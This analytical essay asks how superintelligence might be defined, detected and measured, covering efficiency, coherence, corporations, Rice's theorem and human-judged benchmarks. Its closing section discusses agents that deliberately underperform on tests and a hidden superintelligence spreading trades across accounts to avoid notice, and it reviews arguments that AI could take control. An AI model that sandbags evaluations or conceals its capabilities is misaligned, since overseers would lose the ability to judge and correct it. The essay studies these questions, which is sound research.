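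Yudkowsky also claims that sufficiently optimised agents appear *coherent*. An agent is coherent if a single set of probabilities and utilities could explain all its choices. The usual argument is that incoherent agents waste resources. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to an orange, and an orange to an apple, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one she prefers. If she starts with an apple, she will swap it for an orange, then a banana, then an apple again, and end up with the same fruit and three cents less.

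Anyone watching can see that refusing all three trades is a better strategy. So if an agent is efficient relative to you, you shouldn't be able to catch it in a cycle like this, though it might still have cycles that are too complicated for you to find.

The definition of instrumental efficiency already presupposes much of the coherence that this argument is supposed to establish. It judges an agent's strategy by the agent's own utilities, but someone who prefers each fruit to the next in a circle has no consistent utilities for fruit. Refusing the trades counts as better only because we assume that she would rather end up with the same apple and three more cents.

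Coherence is also too easy to achieve if the agent may care about anything at all. She may enjoy trading and consider three cents a fair price for the fun. Any behaviour would be coherent under Armstrong and Mindermann's reward, which an agent gets for doing whatever it actually does. Calling an agent coherent is informative only if we limit what the agent might want, for example to fruit and money.

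Grace accepts that incoherence gives an agent some reason to change, but doubts that the changes would always make it more coherent. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally. It now prefers bananas to oranges, likes oranges and pears equally, prefers pears to apples, and prefers apples to bananas, which is still a cycle. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successes, but says she doesn't know.

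She also describes a machine that might never face any pressure to become coherent. It keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It doesn't search for new ways to tidy, and none of its rules leads it to modify itself. Such a machine could be useful, and buyers might even prefer it, just as employers often favour people who predictably follow the rules over those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

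Yudkowsky's claim covers only agents that have undergone *sufficient* optimisation, so Grace's machine isn't a counterexample. But the claim leaves open how much optimisation is sufficient, and whether the AI systems that companies build will ever reach that point. A house-tidying machine would probably be far from efficient, since its owner could easily name a better plan whenever something unusual happened.

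### Are corporations superintelligent?

Efficiency could also help to decide whether superintelligences already exist. The novelist Charlie Stross has described today's corporations as "slow AIs", according to O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that a corporation is artificial because the state creates it through a legal agreement, and an intelligent agent because it gathers information, has goals, makes plans and acts on them. This meets the definition of an intelligent agent in a leading AI textbook, but ordinary people do all of this too, so it doesn't show that corporations are *super*intelligent.

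Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* reports that the writer Ramez Naam considers the chip-maker Intel a self-improving "superintelligence". Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* takes the other side of the debate, but accepts that companies far outperform individuals on work that many people can do in parallel. Its example is that Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could.

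Yudkowsky answers that corporations fail the test of efficiency. If you take a company's goal to be its future cash flow, you can't confidently dismiss someone who says it could do 10% better by acting differently. Economic history contains many accounts of companies making obvious mistakes. Economists don't find these accounts suspicious, but they would be suspicious of a report that share prices contained a large, persistent and predictable error.

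He also argues that economic theory doesn't predict efficient companies. If it did, you could get the best nuclear plant design people can imagine just by offering a company a suitable contract. The company would want the payment, and an efficient company would find the best way to earn it.

His evidence from share prices is weaker. Arbital gives no data for its claim that shares commonly rise when a company dismisses its chief executive. A rise would show that traders welcomed the dismissal, but not that the directors should have acted earlier, because they may have only just found a good successor. The rise would be evidence of inefficiency only if traders also believed, correctly, that an earlier dismissal would have been better.

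The strongest part of the case is that companies have no reliable way to combine their employees' skill at strategy. Arbital argues that if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it probably couldn't have played much better than its best player, so it would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

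A simple model shows why adding people helps so little with such tasks. Suppose each employee proposes one plan, and the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the company always chooses the best plan, the average quality of its choice is:

| Employees proposing plans | Average quality of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
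| 1,000 | 132 |

Each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller gain than the last. Even these gains are optimistic, since they assume employees think independently and the company can recognise the best plan. A manager who couldn't tell which plan was best and picked one at random would be back at 100.

In this model, a company that always recognised the best plan would be instrumentally efficient relative to each of its employees, because no employee could propose a better plan than the one it chose. Real companies usually fall short because they don't adopt someone's better idea. Managers also have their own goals. An executive may avoid a profitable plan because she fears personal legal liability. Arbital suggests that few companies run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on whether projects will succeed, perhaps because the results often embarrass overconfident managers.

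### What follows if corporations fail the test

Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. This inference assumes that every superintelligence is efficient, which the short proof failed to show. Arbital's entry says only that an agent efficient in all domains is almost surely superintelligent, which implies nothing about agents that aren't efficient.

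The conclusion is still right by Bostrom's definition, since corporations don't greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains. AISafety.info compares them with Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster. Corporations don't, because no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. A *quality* superintelligence thinks better thoughts than any person can, but ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity as Einstein did. Corporations come closest to *collective* superintelligence, since they can design every part of a phone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom reserves even that term for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people.

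Comparing corporations to a superintelligence can be useful even if corporations aren't superintelligent. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* calls them "a form of very weak superintelligence" and proposes using them to test ways of keeping an AI's goals from drifting. A method that works on a company might still fail on something much more capable, but failure on a company is a reason to doubt the method, unless the cause is peculiar to groups of people.

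Grace criticises the argument that AI is likely to destroy humanity. In outline, the argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, these goals will probably conflict with ours, and the systems will be capable enough to take control. She finds that most of the argument still applies if "AI systems" is replaced with "corporations". Companies pursue profit, which isn't the same as human welfare, and they can do things that no individual can. Yet people don't generally consider them a threat to human survival, so the argument seems to prove too much.

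A defender could answer that the people inside corporations can restrain them, or that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take control. Grace replies that the original argument must then include these conditions, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. Efficiency would be one such condition. When a company pursues a harmful plan, its rivals, regulators and employees can often find a weakness in it. They couldn't find one in an efficient agent's plan, though they might still stop it with enough other advantages.

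Even if Grace is right that the argument needs another premise, conditions other than efficiency would also work. Arbital lists several ways in which an AI could differ from a company. It might think much faster than people, run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and improve its own basic methods of reasoning, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains. An AI could have all these advantages and still not be efficient, because it might make an occasional error that people could predict.

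She also warns against comparing a machine with one person when the relevant rival is a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of his century, worked on it. We therefore shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than any individual to match the project alone.

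But Grace notes an exception for problems where success depends on the best individual. If no mathematician can solve a problem, and working together doesn't help, a machine that can solve it has surpassed the best mathematician and all of humanity at the same time. Arbital similarly contrasts Go, where an agent slightly better than the world champion may be better than any team, with aircraft design, where an agent has to outdo thousands of engineers.

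### Sufficient for many things, necessary for few

A critic in the comments on Arbital accepts that corporations may not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense but doubts that efficiency matters much. The critic takes epistemic efficiency relative to people to mean being "smarter in every way" than they are, and argues that few arguments about superintelligence depend on it. In the critic's view, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes efficient. The critic agrees that an efficient agent would have many interesting effects, but thinks almost all of them could occur without efficiency.

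Most dangers from AI do not require the AI to be efficient in every domain. An AI that finds security flaws in computers faster than people can repair them could do enormous damage even if people could predict that it would overestimate tomorrow's rainfall. It would not even need to be efficient in computer security, because an expert who could improve on one of its attacks in a hundred might still be unable to stop the other ninety-nine.

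The critic makes one exception, for how hard it is for people to do anything useful. Efficiency does mark a boundary here, because if you can't improve on an agent's estimates or choices, your advice can't help it, though your work still could. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may hire him anyway, because typing would take time away from her cases. An efficient agent with limited time might delegate work to people for the same reason.

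The critic adds that assuming an AI is smarter than people in every way makes the safety problem *easier*. One possible reason is that such an AI, if it wanted to help, would foresee at least the problems that people foresee, so it wouldn't cause harm through a misunderstanding that a person could have pointed out. An AI that was brilliant at engineering but poor at understanding people could cause a disaster even if it wanted to help. As a first step, the critic would assume only something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

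A reply defends the assumption of efficiency as extremely plausible given enough cognitive power, with precedents in market prices and game-playing programs. It adds that the assumption gives a short answer to people who predict that an AI would make an obvious mistake, and helps to distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. But it concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

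That concession largely settles the disagreement about necessity. If an argument depends only on an AI noticing one obvious plan, it should assume only that. The weaker assumption is more likely to be true, and a critic can't refute it by showing that the AI makes an error in an unrelated domain.

The reply also claims that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant, because it can't even play chess at a superhuman level. This confuses playing better than any human with making no errors that a human could correct. KataGo could beat any professional in an ordinary game of Go while still making errors that an amateur, once warned, could have corrected.

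## Could people tell that an agent was more capable than they are?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that people "may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", because no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent. They repeat the argument in the journal version (2021). The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

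### What Rice's theorem rules out

A question about programs is *decidable* if some procedure always finishes and gives the right answer for every program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the question "will this program ever stop?" is undecidable. If a checker could always answer it, you could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

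Rice's theorem extends this result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Such a property is undecidable unless every program has it or none does.

To see how the theorem applies here, suppose that S is a superintelligent program and that some checker can always recognise superintelligence. Take any program T, and write a combined program that runs T and then, if T stops, behaves like S. The combined program is superintelligent if T stops, but if T never stops, it never answers anything and so is not superintelligent. You could therefore use the checker to find out whether T stops, which no procedure can always do. Alfonseca and colleagues give the same construction for harm, using a program that runs T and then harms people.

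This is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem also applies to tic-tac-toe. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, since the program might run T before making its first move. But you can easily check a particular program by playing every possible game against it.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies risks to human survival, makes the same point with an analogy. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers study particular programs, and they can write those programs to be easier to analyse.

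Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an undecidable question can be answered in particular cases. But they assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, so that predicting it would mean predicting arbitrary programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people choose what to work out for reasons that others can often understand. So although Rice's theorem rules out a universal detector of superintelligence, it doesn't rule out judging a particular machine correctly.

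### Does superintelligence require speed?

The physicist Matthew Fox doubts that the theorem applies to intelligence at all. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), he points out that it covers only properties that depend solely on a program's outputs. It doesn't cover whether a program has exactly ten internal states, for example, because a program with eleven might give the same outputs. You can decide whether a program has that property by counting its states.

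Fox thinks that intelligence also depends on how long a program takes. If ChatGPT had taken a year to give each of the same replies, people would probably have thought it less intelligent. He is more confident that superintelligence requires speed, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity has to beat them at bullet chess, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Adding pointless steps to any program slows it down without changing its answers. If superintelligence requires speed, a fast program could have it while a slowed copy lacked it, and Rice's theorem would no longer apply.

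Fox claims only that Rice's theorem leaves open whether superintelligence is decidable. Adding a condition about speed often fails to make a property decidable. Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, proved a similar theorem for properties that depend on both a program's outputs and, roughly, how quickly its running time grows as its inputs get longer. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, showed that no algorithm can always tell whether a program runs in polynomial time.

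A fixed time limit, by contrast, can in principle be checked by testing. Suppose a program has to answer every question within a million steps. It can read at most the first million symbols of a question in that time, so you would only need to test finitely many questions. This agrees with another of Gajser's results. For a standard mathematical model of a computer, an algorithm can verify that a program always keeps to a given time limit if and only if, for questions of some length, the limit is too short to read the whole question.

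Superintelligence could therefore be decidable in theory with a fixed time limit, but nobody could carry out the test. There are more than $10^{141}$ possible strings of just 100 letters, and someone would have to mark the answers. People could instead try to prove from a machine's design what it can do, but Fox notes that people understand very little about how today's most advanced AI systems work. In practice, they have to judge from a limited number of tests.

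### What a limited number of tests can show

One predictable error is enough to show that an agent isn't efficient relative to you, provided you know that your prediction wasn't a lucky guess. A consistency check can establish this at once, for example when a chess engine gives different values to two positions that must have the same value. But no number of successes can prove that an agent is efficient, because you might be able to predict an error in its next answer.

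A record without such errors does limit how common they can be. Suppose you examine 300 of an agent's choices, picked at random and independent of one another, and can't improve on any of them. If you could improve on 1% of its choices in general, the chance of finding none in 300 would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

You can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The upper limit after $n$ trials is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to one in a million would take three million trials, and it would never reach zero, however many trials you ran.

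The limit applies only to the kind of situation you tested. If dangerous rings arise by chance in one in 10,000 of KataGo's games, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 300 games has a 97% chance of containing none. KataGo would then show no sign of this weakness until an opponent deliberately created a ring.

To find out whether an agent is *better* than you, you can compete with it, but you need enough games to rule out luck. Suppose it wins 60% of its games against you, ignoring draws, which is a lead of about 70 Elo points. You want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only a 5% chance of seeing a difference if the two of you are really equal. The number of games you need is

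$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.50 + 0.84 \times 0.49}{0.60 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 190.$$

Here 0.50 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single result when the true win rate is 50% and 60%, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and 80%. The same formula gives the number of games for other win rates:

| Agent's true win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|
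| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 75% | 30 |

A large difference in skill is easy to notice but hard to measure. A program 800 Elo points ahead of you should win 99% of its games against you, and one 2,000 points ahead should win 99.999%. Either program would probably win every game of a 20-game match, so you would know that both were better than you, but not that one was far stronger than the other.

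### When people mark the answers

Many skills have no objective test of success like checkmate in chess, so people judge a system by whether it agrees with experts. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that such tests stop working once the system is better than the experts. For example, starting in 1970, grandmasters could have measured progress in computer chess for decades by grading the programs' moves. But by the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won, and about ten years later their grades would have been meaningless.

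Manheim's most worrying examples come from medicine. If a program detects a cancer that no radiologist can see, a test based on the radiologists' labels will count the detection as a mistake, so the program scores lower for outperforming the radiologists.

Suppose experts label scans as showing cancer or not, and their labels are right 90% of the time. If programs are scored by how often they agree with those labels, a program that is always right scores 90%, while one that copies the experts, mistakes included, scores 100% even though it is right only 90% of the time.

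Faulty labels can still rank programs whose mistakes have nothing to do with the experts'. A program that is right 80% of the time would agree with the labels on

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of scans, which is well below the perfect program's 90%. The test is misleading when a program shares the experts' mistakes, and a program that learned from their labels probably does.

We can also use how often people disagree to put an upper limit on their average accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses this limit to show that a program beats the average *annotator* (a person who labels data), even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time, and that when one is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Both are then right at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so they must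 agree at least that often. So if the members of a large panel agree with one another only 64% of the time, their average accuracy can't be above $\sqrt{0.64}$, or 80%.

Suppose a program agrees with the panel's majority answer on 85% of questions. Xu and colleagues prove that the program must be right at least 85% of the time if, when the majority is wrong, the program is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The program is then better than the average annotator. By their formula for limited samples, about 2,000 questions would be enough for 95% confidence.

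Xu and colleagues concluded that several existing language programs very probably outperformed the average annotator on tasks that included judging whether a text was positive or negative. But for questions with only two possible answers, their condition requires a program to be right on more than half of the questions that the majority gets wrong, which is a lot to assume of a program trained on human labels.

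Even if the condition holds, the method is only a partial answer to Manheim's argument. The average annotator may be far less accurate than the best one. Also, a perfect program agrees with the majority only as often as the majority is right. If the majority is right 90% of the time, the method can show that the program is at least 90% accurate, but not that it is perfect.

### How a weaker judge can still tell

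Manheim accepts that people can recognise superhuman ability when something other than their own judgement determines the result. The rules of chess determine the result of a game, so a beginner can see who won even though, by Vinge's principle, she can't predict all of a much stronger player's moves.

In other fields, people may have to wait for results. If a program reports cancers that no radiologist can see, doctors can check whether those patients have visible tumours a year later. Manheim doubts that anyone would do this check. He also points out that outcomes can leave much of an ability untested. Accident records can show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, but the cars have to obey speed limits, so we can't tell from the records whether the cars would still be safer at much higher speeds.

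Manheim thinks the problem is worse for treatments. If a program recommended an effective drug that seemed wrong to doctors, they would reject it and never learn that it worked. They could find out by running a randomised trial, in which they gave the program's treatment to half of the patients, chosen by lot, and their own treatment to the other half, and then counted the survivors. If the program's treatment raised survival from 50% to 60%, a trial with about 390 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The doctors would not need to understand why the treatment worked, but they would have to be willing to give patients a drug that seemed wrong to them.

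People also have to agree on which outcome to count. The post *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* describes a hypothetical system that is better than any human at getting people to donate $5, but worse than humans at getting them to join a monastery. Whether it is superhuman at persuasion depends on what you want it to persuade people to do. The post argues that many important abilities are more like persuasion than like chess in this respect.

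Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a machine gives the two 300-digit prime factors of a number that nobody else can factorise, you can quickly check the answer by multiplying them. Mathematicians can similarly check a proof that none of them could have found. Manheim therefore expects people to notice when machines surpass them in mathematics.

People can see that a machine has outdone them without knowing the best possible answer. If it plans a delivery route through 1,000 towns, they can add up the distances and compare the total with that of the shortest route anyone has found. If the machine's route is shorter, it has done better than people, even if a still shorter route exists.

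With an *interactive proof*, a judge can check a claim by asking questions, even when a complete written proof would be too long to read. Suppose you are colour-blind and have two balls that look identical to you. A friend claims that one is red and the other green. You hide the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again, and ask her whether you swapped them. If she can't tell them apart, she has an even chance of being right each time, and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So if she is right 20 times in a row, you can be almost certain that she sees a difference that you can't.

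In the formal version, a judge with limited computing power puts randomly chosen questions to a *prover* with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a judge limited to polynomial time can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that would take. These problems include working out who would win many board games with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly. The judge could never work out or read the winner's full strategy, but would almost certainly catch a prover who lied about the result.

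Interactive proofs have two limits as tests of real agents. The prover must compute the exact answer, which may take vastly more computation than playing well. KataGo, for example, can't prove that its moves are the best. The claim must also be mathematically precise, so the method can't settle which of two economic plans would reduce poverty more.

*Measuring ASI*, a post on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, proposes reversing the test, since people can only write questions about things they already know. A superintelligence would show its ability by writing questions that even human experts couldn't answer. Writing such questions proves very little on its own, because hard questions can be easy to write. Anyone with a laptop can multiply two secret 300-digit primes and ask an expert for the factors. The expert will fail, and you can reveal the primes to show that the question had an answer,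 but this doesn't show that you are better at mathematics than the expert. A problem with a checkable answer can show superior ability only if the agent solves it without being given the answer beforehand.

### Agents that don't show what they can do

If an agent deliberately underperforms, any test based on behaviour is weaker, because people can't tell from a poor result what the agent could have done. A superintelligence that was hiding might avoid tests altogether, so people would have to look for its effects on the world.

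In a LessWrong discussion, *Living in the shadow of superintelligence*, readers considered whether a superintelligence might already control our world. One suggested looking for conditions that are almost always achieved, since a superintelligence would reliably get what it wanted, and offered the laws of physics as a possible example. But we would expect the laws of physics to hold just as reliably if nobody wanted them to, so they fail Yudkowsky's test for attributing a goal, which is whether assuming the goal helps you predict anything.

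Another reader replied that there is no evidence of such an agent, and that people should carry on as before and reconsider only if they find improbable events with no likely cause. This is sensible advice, but while the lack of such events counts against a superintelligence that would leave obvious traces, it is hardly any evidence against one that could avoid leaving them.

A third reader compared the situation we might be in to that of animals living where humans clear land for crops. A deer can notice that its forest has become a field without knowing what farming is. Similarly, people might see the effects of a superintelligence without recognising them as anyone's work.

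A more practical approach is to look for results that seem too good for any person, such as an anonymous trading account that keeps beating the market. Luck makes such evidence weaker than it looks. If a million traders each have an even chance of beating the market each month, about one will beat it 20 months in a row. A much longer streak would be harder to explain by chance, but an agent that wanted to stay hidden could spread its trades over thousands of accounts so that none had a remarkable record.
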